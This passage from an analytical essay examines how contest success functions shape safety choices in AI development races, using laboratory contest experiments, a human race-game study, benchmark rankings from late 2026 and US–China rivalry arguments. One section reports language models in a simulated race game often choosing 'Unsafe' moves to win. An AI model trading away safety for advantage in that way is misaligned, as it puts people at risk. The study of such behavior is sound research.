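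The third-party axiom requires the odds between A and B to stay even, so all three win a third of the time. But C adds almost nothing new, so A should still win about half the time, with B and C sharing the other half. A's odds against B should therefore rise to about 2 to 1. Gérard Debreu made the same objection to Luce's theory of choice in 1960. In a standard textbook version, a commuter is choosing between a car and a red bus when a blue bus starts running on the same route.

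The problem is the assumption that everyone's luck is independent. If B's and C's Gumbel luck has a correlation of 0.75, A wins 41% of the time and the other two win 29% each. Neither the ratio form nor the difference form can represent these probabilities, whatever the value of r or m.

The error also affects predictions about safety. In one example, three developers have equal capability, e = 1 and m = 4, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their luck is independent, each chooses a safety level of 0.375 and the probability of disaster is 63%. If B's and C's luck has the correlation of 0.75, they each choose 0.22 and A chooses 0.35, which raises the probability to 74%. B and C choose less safety because much of their luck is shared and cancels out between them, so a small lead is more likely to decide which of them finishes ahead.

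If B and C had exactly the same luck, their rivalry would become an all-pay race. Neither would take any precautions, and the probability of disaster would reach 93%, compared with 50% if only A and B were in the race.

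## What experiments and field data show

Data on contests can show whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts under a CSF that an experimenter imposes. Economists have run dozens of experiments on this question, mostly with the lottery form. Data can also show which CSF describes a contest that nobody designed, such as a battle or a patent race. Economists have done far less work on this second question, which requires records of both effort and outcomes.

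### Lottery contests in the laboratory

In 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt published the first laboratory experiment on a lottery contest. Participants competed in pairs for a prize of $8, with a new partner each round, and paid their bids whether or not they won. In equilibrium, each would bid $2. Participants bid significantly more on average, and their bids varied widely.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments of this kind. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%. At that rate, two contestants competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 43 instead of 25, using up 86% of the prize between them. In some experiments the average participant lost money.

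How much contestants overspend depends heavily on the experiment's design. Sheremeta finds more overspending when there are more contestants and when they start with more money relative to the prize. For two contestants who start with as much money as the prize is worth and face a new opponent each round, his regression gives an excess of only about 22%. A later analysis of the same 30 experiments, revisited in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), found that overspending first rises and then falls as starting money grows.

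Two experiments in Sheremeta's review show both influences. Wooyoung Lim, Alexander Matros and Theodore Turocy varied the number of contestants. Sheremeta varied the starting money, giving each of four contestants either 60 or 40 to compete for a prize of 120. The table gives effort per person as a percentage of the prize.

| Experiment | Contestants | Predicted effort | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
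| Lim and colleagues | 2 | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Lim and colleagues | 4 | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| Lim and colleagues | 9 | 9.9% | 32.6% |
| Sheremeta, starting money 60 | 4 | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| Sheremeta, starting money 40 | 4 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

In theory, each contestant should cut its effort by 60% when the group grows from two to nine. The participants in the first experiment hardly cut theirs at all. But Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that most predictions about the direction of change, including the effect of group size, hold up despite the overspending. The predicted directions therefore seem more reliable than the predicted amounts.

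In the earlier lottery-form race with independent risks and low enmity, each developer became more careful as others entered, because a small improvement in performance gained it less. If real developers responded to group size as weakly as these participants did, most of that extra caution would disappear, but each new developer would still add its own risk.

### Contests with more or less luck

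Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, organize the experimental literature around three CSFs: the all-pay form, the ratio form (usually with r = 1), and the rank-order tournament. In a rank-order tournament, each contestant's performance is effort plus luck, and the highest performance wins. The difference form is a tournament in which luck follows a Gumbel distribution, but few experiments use the logistic formula itself. Hirshleifer's predictions of peace and surrender therefore remain largely untested in the laboratory.

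Tournament experiments are the closest substitute, and theory predicts their results well. Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt found in 1987 that average effort came close to the prediction. Later experimenters have generally found less overspending in tournaments than in lottery contests or all-pay auctions.

Tournament experiments often make each unit of effort cost more than the one before, whereas lottery experiments usually charge a constant price, so comparing them does not show that people understand additive luck better than lotteries. Subhasish Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy varied both the prize rule and the cost of effort in a contest among four people for a prize of 80. The prize went either to one winner at random or to everyone in proportion to effort, and the cost per unit was either constant or rising. The equilibrium effort was 15 in every version. Dividing the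 prize brought effort closer to 15 and reduced the differences between participants, and rising costs strengthened the effect. The same lottery formula therefore predicts behavior better when it determines shares of a prize than when it determines chances of winning one.

In all-pay auctions, overspending seems to depend on the number of bidders. Chowdhury and colleagues report overspending with more than two bidders, but not necessarily with two, citing a 1998 experiment by Jan Potters, Casper de Vries and Frans van Winden. Participants in that experiment, and in a 2006 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky, bunched their bids near the top and bottom of the range, whereas two equal bidders in equilibrium would spread them evenly.

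These results suggest that decisiveness changes behavior less than theory predicts. Two contestants competing for a prize of 100 should each spend 25 in a lottery and an average of 50 in an all-pay auction. Sheremeta's regression puts lottery spending at about 30 in a standard design. If auction spending stays near 50, switching from the lottery to the auction raises spending by about 64%, compared with the predicted 100%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments.

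Fewer experiments test decisiveness directly. In their first experiment, Millner and Pratt examined how luck affects effort, but most later experimenters used only the lottery form. Dan Kovenock, Brian Roberson and Sheremeta compared the lottery and all-pay forms in a game about defending a network that fails if any one part falls. Participants behaved as predicted under the all-pay form but not under the lottery form.

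*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* predicts that each contestant works harder in a larger group if very good luck is common, and less hard if it is rare. When many contestants are very lucky, their results are close together at the top, so a little extra effort is more likely to decide who wins. Laboratory and field experiments substantially supported this prediction. A modeller who assumes Gumbel-distributed luck for convenience is therefore also assuming something about how developers respond to new rivals.

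### Would overspending mean less safety?

Contestants in these experiments pay for effort with money, while developers in an AI race also take on danger. Whether the excess effort seen in the experiments would lead to excess danger depends on why people overspend.

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds and then for a prize worth nothing. More than 40% still paid to compete for the worthless prize, and those who bid more for it had also tended to bid more for the real one. Some participants may have felt that the experimenter expected a bid.

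Enjoyment of winning worth 72% of the prize would be enough on its own to explain the median overspending. Suppose two developers with capability 1 enjoy winning this much in the lottery-form race. If they enjoy winning only when no disaster follows, both still choose a safety level of 0.67 at e = 1, because a disaster destroys the enjoyment along with the prize. At e = 0.5, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.74. But if they enjoy winning even when a disaster follows, safety at e = 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.43.

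People may also care about doing better than their rivals. Shakun Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of their participants sought a higher payoff relative to others. In an AI race, this motive would act much like higher enmity, because a rival's safe success would feel like a larger loss.

Mistakes are another explanation, which Sheremeta tested by varying the starting money. Someone who bids at random spends half of the available money on average, or 30 out of 60 and 20 out of 40. Participants who started with 60 spent 29.3 on average and those who started with 40 spent 21.0, compared with an equilibrium effort of 22.5. So mistakes can raise or lower average effort, depending on where the equilibrium lies within the range of possible choices. Sheremeta acknowledges that the larger budget could also have made participants more willing to spend.

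For the same reason, mistakes could make an AI race more or less dangerous. If two equal developers each choose a safety level from 0 to 1 at random, the average level is 0.5. In the lottery-form race with e = 1, choosing at random raises the probability of disaster from 33% to 59%. In the all-pay race, where the equilibrium has no safety, it lowers the probability from 100% to 67%.

Mistakes are likely because a contestant's expected profit changes little with its effort near the equilibrium. In a four-person lottery contest, someone who spends twice the equilibrium amount still keeps 40% of the equilibrium profit. A developer in the lottery-form race has a similarly weak incentive to choose precisely. If it chooses a safety level of 0.50 instead of 0.67, its expected payoff falls by only 10%, but the probability of disaster rises from 33% to 43%.

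People also tend to overestimate small chances and underestimate larger ones. In a contest with many people, each has a small chance of winning and overestimates it, which encourages spending. With only two contestants, the bias reduces spending. Under a standard formula for the bias, each would spend 13 instead of 25 on a prize of 100, so the bias cannot explain overspending in two-person contests. If two developers in the lottery-form race misjudged their chances of winning in this way but judged the danger correctly, they would raise their safety from 0.67 to 0.77.

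Cautious people generally spend less in lottery contests. In a race with e = 1, however, a developer receives either 1 or 0, so whatever its attitude to risk, its best choice is the one that makes 1 most likely. If e is lower, losing safely is a middle outcome, and a cautious developer would give up some chance of winning to make it more likely.

#### Differences between contestants

Participants in identical positions behave very differently, and this alone can make a race more dangerous. If two developers with capability 1 both choose a safety level of 0.7, the probability of disaster is 30%. If one chooses 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average safety level is the same, but under the lottery form the less careful developer wins five times out of six, so the probability of disaster rises to 43%.

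Some changes to the experiments sharply reduce spending. Timothy Cason and colleagues found that two contestants who could talk to each other usually agreed to spend almost nothing. In experiments by Erik Kimbrough and colleagues, participants often settled the contest by flipping a coin, even when nothing bound them to accept the result. The AI race models described earlier mostly leave out communication between competitors. However, a laboratory participant who breaks a promise gains only a few dollars, while a developer who breaks one in an AI race could gain control of an industry.

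### People in an AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which participants can give up safety to move faster. Pairs of people recruited online played the race game introduced earlier, in which a Safe move advances a player 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

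Unsafe development also earned more in each round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe company earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. At the end, the company that was ahead received 100 units, worth £2, and if the two were tied, they split this amount.

A company that won or tied could lose all its earnings in a setback. The probability was the share of its moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% treatment, a company that chose Unsafe for a third of its moves had a 30% risk.

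A total of 340 people completed the experiment. From the second round onward, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. People in the 10% treatment chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in each of the other two, but the experimenters added that treatment later and recruited a different mix of people for it. Of its 97 participants, 67 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% treatment. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the treatment had no significant effect.

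#### What the all-pay prize does

Any lead is enough to win the all-pay prize, which may explain why the risk treatments had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe will tie and earn 59 units each. If one makes a single Unsafe move, it wins outright and earns 110.4 units unless it suffers a setback. With the risk of a setback included, its expected earnings are 109, 103 or 99 units in the three treatments, so even at the highest risk, the first Unsafe move adds 40 units to expected earnings.

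Suppose the experimenters had instead used the lottery form, in which each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total steps, and again let only the winner suffer a setback. One Unsafe move would raise the chance of winning from 50% to just 51.4%. Expected earnings from that move would be 61, 58 and 56 in the three treatments, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The move would raise expected earnings only at the lowest risk, so the treatments should affect players' choices much more. Running the game with both rules would directly test how the CSF affects safety.

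The disaster in this game also leaves the rival unharmed, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their recklessness endangers everyone, or when they would prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster.

#### Responses to the rival

Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the main regression, participants who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own baseline, this ratio was 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

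*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers weaker evidence that falling behind causes unsafe choices than its title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant and not robust to removing one control variable. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The paper describes these analyses as exploratory and warns against reading them as causal.

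The direction is still interesting because weaker contestants in ordinary contests often become discouraged and spend less. In this game, a discouraged company would stop trying to catch up and choose Safe. But Unsafe development carries no penalty for a company that loses, and it earns the company more in every round, so a trailing company has little reason to stop.

Participants also took a test of their attitude to risk, in which they chose among six gambles. Their choices in this test did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

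### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven language models played this race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

The next table compares some of these models with people and with the predictions of an evolutionary model in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. The figures for people leave out the first round.

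| Share of choices that were Unsafe | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor any of these four models made the predicted switch from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost always choosing Safe. The evolutionary model fits the human data better when imitation is very noisy, much as mistakes help to explain behavior in lottery contests. But Claude Opus 5 switched sharply, from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never choosing it at the highest.

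The models were also less varied than people. A clustering program sorted the opening moves of people and models into eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. A simulation that uses copies of one model as the developers could therefore leave out the danger that comes from differences between developers.

A short instruction can change a model's behavior far more than the risk treatments changed people's. Among models given a full range of instructions about their attitude to risk, switching from the most cautious instruction to the most daring raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. The measured rates therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt and are weak evidence of how the same model would act in another setting.

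A model can also make a valid move without following the game. In an audit, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. It was not one of the seven models, so the audit is a reason for caution but does not measure how well those seven understood the race.

The rate of Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as races grew from three to four to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

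Human winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than human losers, and the gap for the models was about 20 points. Under this all-pay rule, a company can get ahead only by making more Unsafe moves, so the less careful company always wins the prize unless the two tie. Under the lottery form, the more careful company would sometimes win.

### Estimating a CSF from real contests

To estimate a CSF, a researcher needs many contests with known efforts and outcomes. The log odds of winning equal r times the gap in log effort under the ratio form, and m times the gap in effort under the difference form. The researcher can estimate r and m with standard regressions, then check which form assigned higher probabilities to the actual results.

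The contests must vary in scale for this to work. In the earlier example, the ratio and difference forms could both give the stronger side a 77% chance at 3 against 2. With the same r and m, the ratio form still predicts 77% at 6 against 4, while the difference form predicts 92%, and about 40 contests at that scale would usually be enough to tell which is right. If the largest contests were only 3.3 against 2.2, the predictions would be 77% and 79%, and the researcher would need about 2,500 contests.

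In *Contest Success Functions: Theory and Evidence*, Hwang (2009) saw no consensus on whether the ratio or the difference form was more plausible, and compared them using battles of widely varying scale from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. He also proposed a general formula that includes both forms as limiting cases, so the best fit can fall between them.

A simple formula with this property gives odds of

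exp(m(k₁^a − k₂^a)/a).

This is the difference form when a = 1, and it approaches the ratio form with r = m as a approaches zero. If a = 0.5 and m is set so that the stronger side wins 77% of the time at 3 against 2, it wins 85% of the time at 6 against 4. If a were estimated to be near 0.5, that would mean doubling both armies helps the larger one, but by less than the difference form implies.

It is also hard to infer cause and effect from historical battles, because commanders choose their forces based on how difficult they expect the fight to be. Suppose r is 2 and one side holds terrain that multiplies its odds by 4. If its commander sends half as many soldiers as the enemy, the two sides are equally likely to win. A researcher who studied many such battles without recording the terrain would estimate r as zero and conclude that numbers don't matter. *On the Production of Victory* (2002)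 takes a broader approach to battles from 1600 to 1973, treating the elements of military theory as inputs to a production function for success in combat.

*How does size matter for military success?* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) uses battles in a virtual world to avoid the measurement problems and biases of historical records. It estimates four CSFs: the ratio form, the logistic form, a form in which the chance of winning rises linearly with the gap in effort, and Beviá and Corchón's relative-difference form. A virtual world can record spending much more accurately than an army's archives, but its designers also wrote the rules of combat, so the best-fitting formula partly reflects those design choices.

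Sport provides many well-recorded contests, but a CSF for soccer has to allow for draws, as the ones Anil Yildizparlak (2018) applied to European matches do. Chowdhury and colleagues note that in lobbying, elections and patent races, researchers often see who won but not how much effort each side made. Without data on effort, researchers cannot tell whether effort or luck decides a contest, because each side wins about equally often both when equals compete and when luck decides.

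None of the AI race models described so far bases its decisiveness on an estimate of this kind. Gan, for example, chose the m that reproduces an assumed speed. Borrowing an exponent from warfare would also require converting the units. In Lanchester's theory of modern combat, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an exponent of 1 for strength is equivalent to an exponent of 2 for soldiers. We cannot infer from either exponent whether an AI developer's strength grows in proportion to its computing power, more slowly or faster.

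## Which form fits frontier AI competition

There are no finished AI races to study, but researchers can still ask what units to measure a lead in, how much luck affects the order of developers, whether one winner takes the prize, and whether any of this is changing. Evidence from late 2026 helps answer all four questions, some much more than others.

### Chips, months and test scores

Developers train AI models with large amounts of compute, and a model's errors fall in a regular way as that amount grows. The usual scaling law is

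L = aC^(−b),

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, C is compute, and a and b are constants. Take b = 0.05 as an illustration. Doubling compute then lowers the loss by 3.4%, whatever the starting amount.

Scaling laws are strong evidence against applying the difference form to raw compute. If one developer trains on 20,000 chips and its rival on 10,000, the leader's model has a 3.4% lower loss. If they train on 1,010,000 and 1,000,000 chips, the gap is still 10,000 chips, but the leader's loss is only 0.05% lower. The difference form would give the leader the same odds in both cases. The ratio form applied to compute, or equivalently the difference form applied to the logarithm of compute, would give the leader better odds in the first case.

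If every developer's compute triples each year, a fixed lead in months is also a fixed percentage lead in compute, so a developer that is three months ahead always has 32% more compute than its rival. On this assumption, Gan's fitted decisiveness of 0.075 a month corresponds to a ratio form in compute with r at about 0.82, which is close to the lottery form.

The two measures give different predictions when growth speeds up. If compute grew ninefold each year, a three-month lead would mean 73% more compute. Keeping r at 0.82 would then raise the leader's predicted chance of winning from 56% to 61%, while keeping m at 0.075 a month would leave it at 56%.

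Scores on AI tests are a worse unit than either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index and introduced a new version on October 27. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the earlier version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the new one, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. The gap appeared because the firm changed its tests, so an estimate of m fitted to index points is valid only for one version of the index.

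### How often first place changes hands

The new version of the index had three leaders in its first three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | First place | Next |
|---|---|---|
| October 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 58 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 57 |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| November 17 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 |

The second row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the third from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). First place passed from Anthropic to Google and then back to Anthropic. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which took third place with a score of 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

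These gaps are small compared with the speed of progress. Google gained nine points in the four weeks between Argon and Carbon. OpenAI gained five in the roughly eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis assessed on September 3 in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, gaining one index point takes between three days and two weeks. This fits a remark by Amodei, which StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

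Release timing can make the leader change often even when research involves no luck, so frequent changes do not show that luck matters much. Suppose two labs improve at the same steady pace and each releases its best model every eight weeks, at times unrelated to the other's releases. A lab that is one week ahead then has the better public model 62% of the time, and a lab that is four weeks ahead has it 88% of the time. The difference form gives nearly the same percentages when m is about 2 a month, which makes the contest almost 30 times as decisive as Gan's value does.

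How often a developer recovers from far behind is more informative. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller Flash class. Argon scored 23 points more than the last such model and brought Google back into the top three. Google lost the public lead for months and stayed in the race, which is evidence against modeling the race as an all-pay contest won by whoever leads at some early date. But Google's unreleased models may have been stronger than its released ones suggested, so the recovery may have been smaller than it looks.

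The order also depends on the test. In the second half of November, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index and Google led Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI led GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields such as chip design and law. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had earlier found a similar split within one index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

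A model with a single performance k for each developer must treat uncertainty about which abilities will matter as part of luck. If the race ends when AI automates AI research, software engineering may matter more than general knowledge. High scores may also be a poor guide to whether an AI can automate that research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for employees.

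### Winning a vote and winning the race

Arena asks people to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same as the logistic difference form. On the usual rating scale, a lead of D points gives odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1, so m is about 0.0058 per point. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its comparisons.

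*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the ratings for November 16 to 22. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, and the highest-rated Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1488. By the formula, Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 in 53% of comparisons and Kimi K3 in 56%.

A modeller should not use these percentages to model an AI race. Arena's rating method uses a logistic curve, so the ratings would be logistic even if another curve described the votes better. They therefore can't be evidence for the difference form.

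Each vote also covers only one comparison, so the outcome of a contest depends on how the comparisons are combined. Suppose 1,001 customers each independently compare Carbon with Fable 5.2. If every customer buys the model they prefer, Carbon gets about 53% of the market. If a single contract goes to the model with more votes, Carbon wins it 98.6% of the time. The same ratings therefore produce nearly equal shares under the first rule and something close to the all-pay form under the second.

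Users may also prefer answers for qualities that don't help a developer win a race. Fable 5.2 was first on the Intelligence Index but had the same Arena rating as Claude Opus 4.6, a much older Anthropic model. IT之家 cautions that Arena ratings reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on nine tests

Carbon's release gives a small test of the third-party axiom behind the ratio and difference forms, because it raised Google's performance overnight while Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models stayed the same. Count a developer as winning a test if it has the highest score among all models. The nine tests in the Intelligence Index then divide as follows:

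| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| October 28 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Carbon took two tests from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Anthropic's odds against OpenAI stayed at 2 to 1, as the axiom requires. But nine tests are too few to conclude much from. If Carbon had taken both of OpenAI's tests and only one of Anthropic's, the odds would have become 3 to 0.

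The axiom is less plausible when customers also consider price. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task on the index and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, although Sol scored only three points lower. If Meta improved a low-cost model, that model would probably draw more customers from Sol than from Opus 5.5. Anthropic's share would then rise relative to OpenAI's, even though neither company had changed its product.

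Copying can also break the axiom. Some developers train their models on a rival model's outputs, which is called distillation. If a Chinese developer learns mainly from Anthropic's models, a breakthrough at Anthropic helps both companies, so their luck is correlated. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. If so, the developers' luck has become less correlated, and the axiom is now a better approximation.

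### One prize or many customers

Customers divide today's market between several developers instead of all choosing the best model. Among the ten highest-scoring models in October, the cost per task varied more than 13-fold, so customers have reason to use different models for different work. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2.

Developers also set prices as if customers could switch. Google launched Argon and Carbon at half price, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. These are reasons to model commercial competition with a smooth CSF whose output is market share.

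Revenue shares are more direct evidence, but they do not measure decisiveness alone. If two equally capable developers had 60% and 40% of revenue, the difference would have to come from a factor other than capability, such as an existing customer base. In the formula with unequal weights, a₁/a₂ would be 1.5, and the shares would be the same at every value of r. Estimating r requires measuring how much revenue moves when one developer gains a lead in capability, after allowing for changes in price.

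Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much a leader can charge for ordinary work. How far they trail the leader is disputed because it depends on the tests. The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model was 3 points on the previous version of the Intelligence Index and 12 on the new one. Even the 12-point gap is measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models with released weights scored 32, compared with 58 for the leader and 36 for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. They can compete for low-priced work but put less pressure on the most capable models.

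#### The case for a single winner

People who expect one winner usually have a later prize in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country that reaches AGI a few months after a rival could fall permanently behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes him and the commentator Hunter Ash, who makes a similar argument and calls the race winner-takes-all.

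For companies, the argument is that a developer whose system can automate AI research will speed up its own research and extend its lead until no rival can catch up. It can then take over markets that rivals once shared. The argument fails if rivals automate their own research soon afterwards or copy the result.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic. This supports the first step, but it also suggests that several developers are approaching automation together, which makes the last step less likely.

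Even a small chance of a single winner can greatly increase the incentive to cut safety. Suppose a developer believes there is a 90% chance that m is 0.075 a month and a 10% chance that it is 1. At a tie, a slight lead then raises its chance of winning as much as if m were 0.17, more than twice as much as if m were 0.075. If the 10% possibility is instead a true all-pay race, an arbitrarily small lead raises a tied developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Two equal developers then always have a reason to cut safety slightly, even though they think a single winner is unlikely.

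### Rivalry between the United States and China

States compete for security as well as income, so evidence about customers says little about their contest. The race would be close to all-pay if the first state with a superintelligent system gained a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what this would require:

- Military capability would have to jump very suddenly. If it improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up.
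- The system would have to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons.

They add that rivals who see a decisive advantage coming could attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. The leader would then have to win a second contest, which the CSF for AI development does not describe.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the second condition. He argues that AGI will not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against its missiles. An attacker could not fully test such a complex operation in advance, and a defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect control systems from networks. A state that came second would then still be safe from invasion, which means lower enmity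 in an AI race model.

Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders may act on a feared advantage even if it is technically impossible. The CSF that leaders believe applies matters more for predicting safety than the true one. A state that wrongly believes it is in an all-pay race would cut as many corners on safety as if it were right.

#### Restraint with a single winner

Even if one state would take everything, both might prefer to pause. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, each state gains W if it builds the first system safely and loses W if its rival does. With probability q, the winner loses control, which costs both states D. If one state builds while the other pauses, the builder expects

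(1 − q)W − qD.

A mutual pause is therefore stable if q is at least W/(W + D). When losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The formula does not include the states' chances of winning if both build, so the CSF cannot change the threshold. Roussel and colleagues call this situation, in which a mutual pause and racing are both stable, Trust. Each state needs to know that the other will pause, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification.

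The CSF affects how much of its lead the front-runner can use for safety. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is nine months, the leader in an all-pay race could delay by almost nine months without lowering its chance of winning. Under the difference form, using Gan's m for illustration, a six-month delay would lower that chance from 66% to 56%.

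Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would first pause AI research and try to negotiate with China. If that failed, he thinks the United States should continue "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is close to all-pay reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland considers the lead far too short for the many years of slower development he thinks safety requires.

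The form also affects how a proposed slowdown looks to the follower. In an all-pay race, a follower that accepted an equal delay for both states would be agreeing to lose. Under the difference form, it would keep its existing chance of winning while the danger fell. When several American chief executives called for a slowdown in September, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. That response is consistent with a follower that thinks a small lead is decisive, but also with one that doubts the Americans would slow down.

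### Whether AI-driven research makes leads compound

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, and in his September essay that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Faster progress can raise the value of a lead even if the gap in months stays the same. The next table shows this for a three-month lead under the lottery form applied to capability.

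| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to its rival's | Leader's chance of winning | Equivalent m per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 54% | 0.06 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 59% | 0.12 |
| 3 months | 2 | 67% | 0.23 |
| 1 month | 8 | 89% | 0.69 |

A modeller who applies the ratio form to capability therefore predicts that the contest becomes more decisive in calendar time, even if r stays fixed. To get the same prediction from the difference form applied to dates, the modeller has to assume that m rises.

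If the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later, it stays three months behind, although the capability gap widens in the meantime. The lead would grow in months only if the leader had an advantage the follower does not get later, such as taking the follower's customers or chip supply.

Lifland's forecasts show how delays can accumulate. He considers a rule under which a developer must wait before using each new model for AI research. With a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, his model predicts a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating AI research and about four weeks in automating nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The second is delayed more because the wait applies to more generations of models before it is reached. These estimates depend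 on the model being right, and they have wide uncertainty.

The public rankings do not yet show a leader pulling away. Google overtook Anthropic in October, a day after trailing it by eight points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close together in mid-November. The wider gap to open-weight models appeared when Artificial Analysis changed the tests, so it is not evidence that leads compound either. But developers can use a model for research before they release it, so the rankings might not show a growing private lead until late.

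### What developers are willing to give up

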